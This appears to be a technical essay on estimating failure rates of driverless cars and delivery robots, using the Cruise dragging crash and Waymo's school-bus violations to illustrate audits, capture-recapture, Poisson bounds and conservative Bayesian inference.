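### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and acknowledged that the car had classified the collision as a side impact.

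The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what the car had registered. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car detected the other car hitting the woman and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before striking her. She then fell, and most of her body, apart from her legs, was out of the lidar's view. The car's left wheel ran over her before it stopped. Because it had mistaken the collision for a side impact, it then moved off at 7.7 miles per hour to pull over to the kerb. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car had misjudged its location and was already in the lane beside the kerb.

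Pulling over was meant to make the car safer, but here it caused further injury. A runtime monitor that checked only whether the car pulled over after a side impact would have recorded no failure.

The people supervising the car did not have the information in time either. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's remote staff in Arizona received a three-second video after the car had already begun to pull over. According to a timeline in The Autopian, the car sent a 14-second video three minutes after the crash, but the video left out the pull-over and the dragging. Contractors reached the scene 48 minutes after the crash, and one noticed blood and skin on the road, which showed that the car had moved after the first impact.

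Cruise then gave some regulators an incomplete account. Documents described by Fortune (2024) show that Cruise initially said the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it a video of only part of the event, according to Luu, who published a condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

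Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that in several meetings Cruise played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging. The department and Cruise disagreed about what officials had been shown, but nobody disputed that the crash occurred.

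A count of crashes would have included this one from the first night, but an analyst who graded its severity from the car's own classification or the 14-second video would have missed the dragging. To avoid this, a company can keep recording until the car has been stopped for some time, and reviewers can compare the recording with photographs and witness accounts before they classify the event.

### Waymo cars and school buses in Austin

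Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is displaying its red lights to load or unload children. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district found that Waymo's driverless cars were repeatedly passing its buses. The district could check this unusually well because all 519 of its buses had carried cameras since 2024 to record vehicles that passed illegally, according to School Transportation News.

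The district discovered its problem with Waymo only after a widely reported incident in Atlanta, in which a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus, led officials to review their own camera footage. A district police official says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. The federal agency NHTSA also learned of the problem from outside the company. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason for the investigation the agency opened on 17 October.

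Waymo's own *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event earlier, to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo says its field monitoring identified this event, which did not lead to a citation. It does not say when its engineers first recognized the event as part of a wider problem. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of passings.

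The cause was a conflict between waiting for school buses and staying out of their way. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction that should move on. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

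The school district counted more passings than Waymo did. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta recorded nine between May 2025 and January 2026. The totals do not necessarily contradict each other, because Waymo counted citations caused by one defect and the schools counted every passing their cameras caught. Any passing before the September software reached the fleet probably had a different cause, so a count limited to the recalled defect would omit it.

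Five of Austin's 19 passings came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have received the correction, since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. But the passings continued after that date. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen passings in Austin, including at least four since the update.

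One of the later cases involved human error. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out.

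In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's correction was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, but the public filing gives no total. The majority shows that the correction failed to stop the passings. It does not show that the rate increased, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only two months before the correction and the agency may have counted incidents over a longer period afterwards.

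Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Before treating this as evidence of improvement, an analyst would need to know how often its cars met school buses over those months, which include the summer holidays, and how many of those buses had cameras. Even in Austin, an error at any of three steps can lower the number of citations. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software selects possible violations, a contractor's staff remove the ones they consider mistaken, and the district's police decide whether to issue a citation.

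### Why reviewing alarms does not reveal the miss rate

Reviewing every alarm shows how many alarms were correct, but not how many failures produced no alarm. For example, a program might read chest X-rays, send suspicious images to a doctor, and report the others as normal without anyone looking at them.

Suppose a program reads 10,000 X-rays and flags 500, and doctors check the flagged images and find disease in 400. They know that 80% of the alarms were correct, but not what share of the diseased patients the program found. That share is 100% if the program missed nobody, and 50% if another 400 patients with disease were among the 9,500 normal reports. The doctors can't tell which is true, because they would see the same 500 images in both cases.

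To find out, the hospital can send doctors a random tenth of the images that the program called normal. If they find disease in 4 of the 950, the best estimate is 40 missed patients among all 9,500. The program would then have found 400 of the 440 patients with disease, or 91%. Because the sample contains only four misses, the 95% range is wide, from about 80% to 97%. The hospital could also wait for later diagnoses, but some patients will be treated elsewhere, and a slow-growing disease may not appear for years.

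*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system operates. Engineers therefore watch for changes in its inputs or predictions instead. If a hospital uses a program to read X-rays, a change in the images could alert it that a new X-ray machine was causing trouble, but would not show how many patients the program had missed.

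### Auditing a random sample

The delivery robots pose the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose their monitor flagged 500 crossings as dangerous, and reviewers confirmed 200 of them. About 10 million crossings were not flagged. The reviewers chose 3,000 of these at random, watched the full recordings and found no dangerous ones.

The rule for a record with no failures applies here too. With 95% confidence, the share of missed dangers is below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. An audit that finds no missed dangers is therefore still consistent with up to about 10,000 of them in 10 million. If there were that many, the monitor would have detected only 200 out of 10,200, or about 2%.

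To bring the limit down to 100 missed dangers, the reviewers would have to watch 300,000 crossings without finding one, which would take 833 hours at ten seconds each. They could use their time better by watching a larger share of the crossings where they expect misses. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged crossings took place at busy junctions and 9.9 million on quiet streets. The reviewers watch 2,000 of the crossings at busy junctions and find four misses, and watch 1,000 of those on quiet streets and find none.

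The estimate for the busy junctions is 4/2,000 × 100,000, or 200 missed dangers. For the quiet streets, the upper limit is 3/1,000 × 9.9 million, or about 29,700. The reviewers found real misses for engineers to study, but the estimate for the quiet streets is more uncertain than it was with the original sample. Applying the combined rate of 4/3,000 to all 10 million crossings would wrongly give 13,333, because the reviewers deliberately watched a much larger share of the busy crossings.

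These calculations assume that reviewers recognize every danger in the recordings. If they recognize only 80% of the dangers, the original limit rises from 10,000 to 12,500. If mud covers the only camera, reviewers cannot recognize the danger, and a larger sample from that camera will not help.

### Comparing two observers

A second observer can reveal dangerous crossings that the monitor missed, without anyone reviewing millions of crossings. Suppose the robots' monitor records 80 dangerous crossings in one district over a month. Street camera operators, who do not see the monitor's alarms, record 50. An analyst compares the times and places and finds 40 events on both lists.

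The monitor found 40 of the cameras' 50 events, or 80%. If it finds the same share of all dangerous crossings, its 80 events must be 80% of the total, so the total is

80 × 50 / 40 = 100

The two lists together contain 90 different events, which leaves an estimated 10 that neither observer recorded. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They mark some animals, release them, and count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

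The estimate depends on the two observers missing events independently. Suppose 50 more dangerous crossings happened in thick fog, where neither the robots nor the cameras could see. The true total is then 150, but the two lists still contain 80 and 50 events, with 40 on both, so the formula still gives 100. A common calculation of the sampling error gives a 95% range of about 90 to 109, far below the true total, because it allows for chance but not for a blind spot that both observers share.

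A less extreme form of this problem is more likely. If both observers detect dramatic events easily but often miss subtle ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. The estimate will be too high if the cameras mainly cover places where the robots' sensors work badly, because the overlap will then be too small. An analyst can reduce these errors by making separate estimates for day and night, or for clear weather and rain, but the estimates will still leave out events that neither observer can ever detect.

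Mistakes in matching the lists also distort the estimate. If inaccurate clocks prevent the analyst from recognizing 5 of the 40 shared events, the formula gives 80 × 50 / 35, or 114, instead of 100. The observers must also work independently. In Austin, an analyst could compare Waymo's field monitoring with the bus cameras, but could not replace Waymo's list with the 12 citations in the recall. Police issue those citations on outside evidence, such as the bus footage, so the comparison would partly check the footage against itself. Neither side has published the matched lists needed for the calculation.

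### Correcting an alarm rate for the monitor's errors

Once an analyst knows how often a monitor makes each kind of mistake, the alarm rate itself can provide an estimate of the danger rate. The monitor's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous crossings in which it raises an alarm, which is its detection probability for those events. Its *specificity* is the share of safe crossings in which it stays silent. If *p* is the true share of dangerous crossings, then

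alarm rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first part of the sum is the correct alarms and the second part is the false ones. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a more cautious version of the robots' monitor raises an alarm in 1% of crossings, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. Then

*p* = (0.01 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.795 ≈ 0.63%

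In 10 million crossings, the monitor raises 100,000 alarms. About 62,900 crossings are dangerous, of which the monitor detects about 50,300 and misses 12,600. The other 49,700 alarms are false. Counting alarms would overstate the number of dangerous crossings by more than half, even though the monitor misses a fifth of them.

The result is very sensitive to the specificity, because nearly all crossings are safe and even a small error rate among them produces many alarms:

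| Specificity | Estimated share of dangerous crossings |
|---|---|
| 99.2% | 0.25% |
| 99.5% | 0.63% |
| 99.8% | 1.0% |

A difference of 0.6 percentage points in specificity changes the estimate fourfold. At a specificity of 99.0%, false alarms would account for the entire alarm rate and the estimate would be zero. At lower specificities the estimate would be negative, which means that at least one input is wrong or that the alarm rate was low by chance.

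Measuring specificity this precisely takes a large sample. If reviewers examine 1,000 crossings known to be safe and find five false alarms, the 95% range for specificity is about 98.8% to 99.8%, which includes values that make the estimated share of dangerous crossings negative. With 50 false alarms in 10,000 safe crossings, the range narrows to about 99.3% to 99.6%. That estimate then lies between about 0.43% and 0.79%, without accounting for uncertainty about sensitivity.

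The sample must also resemble the operation that produced the alarms. Cheng and colleagues chose one of their thresholds to give false alarms in 1% of safe highway frames. When they applied it to other runs of the same simulated highway, their reported results imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.9%. Suppose the robots' specificity also fell from 99% to 98.1%, and all 10 million crossings were safe. If the analyst still used 99%, with a sensitivity of 80%, the formula would give an estimate of about 114,000 dangerous crossings.

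## Calculating a failure rate when failures are rare

If the hypothetical delivery robots injured two people in 10 million crossings, the simplest estimate of their failure rate would be 0.2 injuries per million crossings. Equally safe robots could, by chance, have injured nobody or four people in the same number of crossings. An assessor therefore reports the range of rates that could plausibly have produced the count, which is wide relative to the estimate when the count is small.

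### Poisson intervals

If failures are rare and independent, the number that occur in a fixed amount of exposure follows the Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* failures is

e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

For *k* = 0 this is simply e^(−*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3. That is the 3 in the formula 3/*n* for a record with no failures. For a record with one failure, the upper limit is the value of *m* at which a count of zero or one would turn up only 5% of the time:

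e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.74, so one injury in 10 million crossings gives an upper limit of 0.47 injuries per million crossings. A two-sided interval splits the 5% equally between its ends. Its lower end is the injury rate that would produce a count this high or higher 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate that would produce a count this low or lower 2.5% of the time.

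| Injuries in 10 million crossings | Estimate per million | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.003 to 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.16 to 1.17 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.22 to 3.09 | 2.91 |

If all the crossings took place in the conditions the owner's claim covers, the data would still support the claim of fewer than one injury per million with four injuries, which give an upper limit of 0.92, but not with five.

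### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, examined whether test driving alone could demonstrate that driverless cars are safe. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need a record without a single death over

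3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A larger fleet would need to drive the same total distance but would finish sooner. A fleet of 3,067 vehicles, the number in Waymo's school-bus recall, would need about five months on the same non-stop schedule.

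The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the 3.0 becomes 4.74 and the distance rises to 435 million miles. Testing for less serious harms takes far less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the vehicles match that rate.

Measuring a rate precisely takes much longer than showing that it lies below a limit. For counts above about 30, Kalra and Paddock approximate the 95% interval as the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. The margin relative to the count is then 1.96/√*k*. To bring it down to 20%, the assessor needs

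*k* = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

At the 2013 rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles, which the fleet of 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive. If the cars were twice as safe, measuring their death rate with the same precision would take twice as many miles.

### Allowing for failures that nobody recorded

All of these bounds apply to recorded failures. If the monitoring records each injury with detection probability *d*, the rate of recorded injuries is the true rate multiplied by *d*. A record with no injuries limits that product to 3/*n*, so

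true rate ≤ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

With 10 million crossings and perfect detection, the bound is 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.30 injuries per million crossings. If *d* is 0.8, the bound rises to about 0.37 per million. The data would support the owner's claim of one injury per million as long as the monitoring recorded at least 30% of injuries. If it recorded only 10%, the bound would be 3 per million, too high to support the claim.

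As *d* approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. An assessor who can't rule out that the monitoring misses nearly every failure can't put an upper bound on the failure rate, however many clean crossings the log contains.

An audit or a second observer can supply a value for *d*, but that value is uncertain too. The comparison with street cameras gave an estimate of 0.8 from only 50 events, so the 95% range runs from 0.66 to 0.90. To keep 95% confidence in the final bound, the assessor can split the allowed 5% chance of error equally between *d* and the failure count. The 3.0 then becomes 3.7, *d* takes its lower limit of 0.66, and the bound is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, nearly twice the figure for perfect detection.

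Even this bound depends on the assumption that the monitoring detects the same proportion of injuries as of dangerous crossings. It might detect a higher proportion of injuries, because injured people complain, or a lower one, for example if a cyclist swerves to avoid a robot and falls after the robot has driven on.

### Priors and posteriors

People deciding whether to deploy a system usually want to know the probability that it is safe, which a classical bound does not provide. Bayesian inference does, but the assessor must first state how probable each failure rate seemed before the data arrived. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. The assessor multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the observed record at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*.

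Suppose an assessor thinks the robots' injury rate is either 1 or 3 per 10 million crossings and considers the two equally likely. At the lower rate, 10 million crossings pass without an injury 36.8% of the time. At the higher rate, they do so 5.0% of the time. After a clean record, the probability of the lower rate is

0.5 × 0.368 / (0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 0.050) ≈ 0.88

In practice, assessors believe that more than two rates are possible. They usually choose a smooth curve that covers every rate from zero to one, often for mathematical convenience. One popular choice, the uniform prior, treats all rates as equally likely. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that for a record without failures, the number of miles this prior requires differs by only one from the classical calculation.

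A uniform prior is less neutral than it may look, because it implies an even chance that the robots injure somebody in more than half of their crossings. Nobody who believed that would allow them onto a street. An unrealistic prior does little harm when there are many failures, because the data outweigh it, but its shape can determine the result when there are no failures or only one. Zhao and colleagues warn that using a complete prior in that case adds assumptions that the assessor never meant to make and can't justify.

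### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires an assessor to state only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 50% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million." Here the rate is the engineering goal, ε, and the confidence is θ. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim being assessed, and the assessor reports that confidence.

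For a clean record, the worst prior has a simple form. The assessor wants to know whether the rate is below some bound *p*, which is higher than ε. Three choices make the answer as pessimistic as the stated belief allows:

- All of the favourable belief, θ, goes on the rate ε itself. Of the rates that meet the goal, this is the one least likely to produce a clean record.
- All of the remaining belief, 1 − θ, goes just above *p*. Of the rates that break the claim, these are the most likely to produce a clean record.
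- No belief goes on the rates between ε and *p*, because they would support the claim.

After *n* trials without a failure, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is below *p* is therefore

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

With θ = 0.5, ε = 10⁻⁷, *p* = 3 × 10⁻⁷ and *n* = 10 million, the result is about 0.88, by the same arithmetic as in the example with two rates. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence in the goal can therefore be at least 88% confident in the bound, whatever the rest of the prior looks like.

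The classical calculation gives 95% confidence for the same bound and the same record. The 95% and the 88% can both be right because they measure different things. Only the 88% is a probability that the rate is below the bound, and it depends on the assessor's belief that the system meets the goal.

The starting belief also affects how long the robots must operate. For large *n*, the number of clean crossings needed to reach 95% is approximately

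*n* = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

| Prior confidence in the goal | Lowest confidence after 10 million clean crossings | Clean crossings needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 25.7 million |
| 50% | 88% | 14.7 million |
| 90% | 98.5% | 3.7 million |

Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison for driverless cars, using RAND's benchmark and a goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet that goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million miles. The classical figure is 275 million.

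No clean record, however long, can support a bound below the engineering goal. The assessor has expressed no belief in any lower rate, so the worst prior gives such a bound zero confidence. A bound only slightly above the goal requires a very long clean record. With 50% prior confidence, showing that the robots' rate is below 1.1 in 10 million would take about 294 million clean crossings.

### The cost of one failure

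A single failure can reduce conservative confidence much more than classical confidence. Suppose somebody was injured in one of the 10 million crossings. Classical confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10 million falls from 95% to 80%. To calculate the conservative figure, the assessor also needs a floor, the lowest rate achievable in practice. With a floor of one injury per billion crossings, conservative confidence falls from 88% to about 6%.

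The worst prior places the favourable belief on the goal of 1 in 10 million after a clean record, but on the floor after an injury. The floor is worse after an injury because robots that safe would have had only a 1% chance of injuring exactly one person in 10 million crossings. Robots with a rate of 3 in 10 million would have had a 15% chance, so the injury is strong evidence for the higher rate.

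If the favourable belief had stayed at the goal, the confidence would have been 71%. The difference between 6% and 71% comes entirely from beliefs the assessor did not state. An assessor with evidence that the robots' failure rate is unlikely to be close to the floor can add that evidence to the prior, which will raise the lowest confidence.

The floor does not affect the result when there have been no failures, so an assessor may choose it carelessly. After one injury, the robots would need a total of 28.9 million crossings without another to reach 95% confidence if the floor is one in a billion, and 51.9 million if it is one in a trillion. In one example by Zhao and colleagues, with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, one death raises the distance needed to support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles to 3.88 billion miles. With the uniform prior, the distance after one death would be 1.15 billion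 miles. Assessors can show readers how much the choice of floor matters by reporting results for several.

### Failures of unknown type

A log may show that a safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it was a false alarm or a miss. Salako and Muhammad calculate how this missing detail affects conservative confidence. In their example, an assessor starts with 90% confidence that a car's monitor makes fewer than 1.09 errors per 10 billion decisions, and requires 95% confidence in a bound on its error rate. If the record contains no errors, the result is the same whether or not the log can distinguish false alarms from misses.

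After one error, the results differ enormously. Suppose the monitor had already made about 900 billion correct decisions.

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed to return to 95% |
|---|---|
| Error of unknown type | About 10 billion |
| Type of error, and a floor for each type's rate | About 10 trillion |
| Type of error, but a floor only for the combined rate | No number is enough |

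At 85 checks a second, one monitor would need about 3,700 years to make 10 trillion decisions.

The last row arises because a combined floor allows for a monitor that sometimes misses a danger but can never raise a false alarm. If the assessor's evidence doesn't exclude such a monitor, the worst prior can place all of the favourable belief on it. A single false alarm then rules it out, and no favourable belief remains for later successes to strengthen. Salako and Muhammad set a separate floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type of error, which makes the false alarm extremely unlikely rather than impossible, so confidence can recover, but slowly.

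Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who enters one error without knowing whether it was a false alarm or a miss can get a result that is too optimistic, even with the most pessimistic prior. In their example, learning the type of error would lower the assessor's conservative confidence in either case.

Learning whether a failure was a false alarm or a miss can reduce the lowest confidence over many priors, whichever type it was. This seems paradoxical because it could not happen with a single prior. For any one prior, the confidence without the type is a weighted average of the confidence after a false alarm and the confidence after a miss, so they cannot both be lower than that average. But the prior that gives the lowest confidence after a false alarm is different from the prior that gives the lowest confidence after a miss. When the type is unknown, no single prior gives both of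 these lowest values.

To remain conservative, the assessor can calculate the lowest confidence for every possible combination of error types and report the smallest result. Two errors of unknown type require three calculations, because they could be two false alarms, two misses or one of each. If the assessor has only a combined floor, the smallest result is zero. A company can avoid this by recording the type of each error and collecting evidence about how often comparable monitors make each type. Salako and Muhammad chose their targets for illustration rather than deriving them from crash rates, so the size of the penalty would differ for a real monitor.

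A prior that is pessimistic for one calculation can be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues took the worst prior for the expected failure rate and used it to calculate confidence in a bound, and the confidence came out too high. When they used the worst prior for confidence to calculate the expected failure rate, the result was also too optimistic. An assessor who needs both figures has to find the worst prior for each.

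### Correlated outcomes

The calculations so far assume that crossings are independent. Suppose instead that ten injuries came from two incidents that each hurt five people. Treating the injuries as independent gives a Poisson interval of 4.8 to 18.4. But the data contain only two independent incidents, and the interval for two is 0.24 to 7.2. If every incident hurts five people, the interval for injuries is five times that, or 1.2 to 36.

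Correlation between runs can also make a clean record misleading. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, used a model with two unknown probabilities: the chance that a given run of the software fails, and the chance that a run fails if the previous one failed. The runs are independent if the two probabilities are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher. In the extreme case, every run has the same result as the first.

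Software of that extreme kind could have an unacceptable overall failure rate and still be almost certain to produce a clean record of any length. The worst prior therefore assigns the assessor's doubt about independence to such software. Suppose the assessor is again 50% confident that the delivery robots meet the goal of 1 injury in 10 million crossings, and now also puts a 1% probability on outcomes being positively correlated. The lowest confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10 million changes as follows.

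| Clean crossings | Confidence if outcomes are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 73% | 72% |
| 10 million | 88% | 84% |
| 15 million | 95% | 88% |
| 20 million | 98% | 86% |
| 30 million | 99.8% | 71% |
| 50 million | More than 99.9% | 25% |

With 1% doubt, confidence peaks at about 88% and then falls, even though the robots have injured nobody. At first, the clean record mainly counts against independent outcomes with a rate of 3 in 10 million. Later it also counts against robots that meet the goal. Over 50 million crossings, robots with a rate of 1 in 10 million should injure about five people, and they have only a 0.7% chance of injuring nobody. A clean record is nearly certain in the extreme correlated case, so the probability of that case grows from 1% until it becomes the most likely explanation.

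Salako and Zhao suggest that a record could show too few failures because the test cases were unusually easy, or because the procedure that checks the results failed to recognise failures. The robots, for example, might have travelled on quiet routes, or the system for reporting injuries might be broken. If the robots were expected to injure five people and no injuries have been reported, somebody should check that the reports are getting through.

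A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a failure rate. With a goal of 1 failure in 100,000, Salako and Zhao calculate that 100,000 tests without a failure support a 99% bound of 4.7 failures per 100,000 if the tests are certain to be independent. A prior probability of 0.35% that the tests are positively correlated raises the bound to 1 in 10. Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall in confidence with a more detailed model, in which false alarms and misses can each affect the next decision. The model that assumed independence was the most optimistic they compared, but the models agreed for longer when the doubt was small and prior confidence in the goal was high.

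The fall in confidence also depends on assuming that the system can't be perfect. If the assessor were instead 50% confident that the robots could never injure anyone, a clean record would never count against that belief, and confidence would rise towards 98%. Salako and Zhao apply this version to nuclear protection systems, which may be simple enough to contain no faults. They reject it for driverless cars, which depend on imperfect machine learning.

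A few failures can help build confidence that the robots meet the safety goal. If they injure one person and then complete many crossings safely, their outcomes can't be perfectly correlated, because every crossing after the first injury would also have caused one. In Salako and Zhao's examples, confidence can then climb towards certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of successes needed. But if the assessor's suspicion of positive correlation is at least as strong as their confidence that the goal is met, isolated failures reduce the conservative confidence to zero, and further successes don't restore it.

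More crossings with no recorded failures will not remove the doubt that caused the fall. An assessor can investigate that doubt directly by staging collisions to test the injury reports, or by checking whether the routes and weather in the log match those in the claim.

### Whether the prior decides the conclusion

A sceptic could say that the result of conservative Bayesian inference mostly reflects the assessor's own prior opinion. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a confident assessor requires 69 million miles of driving and a doubtful one requires 476 million, even though both would watch the same cars. The confident assessor's prior is also bold, since it assigns 90% confidence, before any road testing, to the cars being 100 times safer than human drivers. Salako and Muhammad concede in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025)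 that for extremely demanding targets the method needs partial priors "that strongly influence the inference".

Defenders of the method reply that complete priors have the same influence and make it harder to see. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a safety system must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three broad ranges of failure rate, and look for the worst prior that matches them. The number of failure-free demands required rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they divide the ranges. Most of the apparent strength of the original result therefore came from the uniform prior's shape within those ranges, which the assessor may have had no reason to choose.

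An assessor can also report separately what the record contributes. In the formula for a clean record, the odds in favour of the claim are the prior odds multiplied by approximately

e^(*n*(*p* − ε))

For the robots' 10 million crossings, this factor is e², or about 7.4. Readers can multiply their own prior odds by it. A reader who starts at even odds ends up 88% confident that the robots meet the goal, and one who wants to reach 95% has to start with at least 72% confidence. The factor depends on the goal and the bound, so the assessor should set both before looking at the record.

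The dispute is then about whether any evidence supports 72%. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved free of dangerous faults. Simulation can add to this evidence, as can a protective monitor simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Where measurements are lacking, assessors can use structured interviews with experts, as the American nuclear risk assessments known as NUREG-1150 did, according to Salako and Muhammad.

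These methods make the reasons for a prior easier to inspect, but they don't show that the number is right. Checking whether experts who say "90% confident" are right nine times out of ten would require many earlier judgments about comparable systems, each followed by enough operation to reveal the true failure rate. For rates near 1 in 10 million, such records will be scarce. If an assessor has no good evidence for θ, the classical bound is the better figure to publish.

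## Comparing a robotaxi fleet with human drivers

To decide whether robotaxis make the streets safer, a regulator needs to compare their failure rate with a baseline, usually the rate at which people crash in the same places. Waymo offers the best worked case because other operators publish little or none of their mileage. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77. Its two headline figures follow from those rates:

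1 − 0.67/3.77 ≈ 82% fewer injury crashes

(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 ≈ 841 fewer injury crashes

Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about 182. These were still the newest figures in late November 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so the next update should cover roughly 320 million miles.

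### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo records how far and where its cars drive, but nobody keeps such a record for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines police crash reports with state estimates of miles travelled. It matches the human data to the vehicle types, road types and places in Waymo's record. Waymo's current comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them so far.

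Matching by city is too coarse, because human crash rates are higher in dense districts, where robotaxis spend much of their time. Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If a robotaxi fleet drives 75% of its miles downtown, its benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or 5 per million. People who drive only 25% of their miles downtown would average 3. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the states publish mileage only as an annual average.

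The two rates must also use the same unit. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the comparable human figure is 3.3. An analyst who used 1.9 would overstate the robotaxis' crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of nearly 1.8.

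Police files list only the vehicles that made contact in a crash, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi made another driver swerve into a wall, Waymo would not count the crash. The human benchmark also leaves out drivers who cause crashes this way, but nobody knows whether robotaxis do so more or less often than people.

The last step adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Robotaxi companies must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, so a direct comparison would favour human drivers. If police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true human rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or about 47% higher.

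### Removing the correction for unreported crashes

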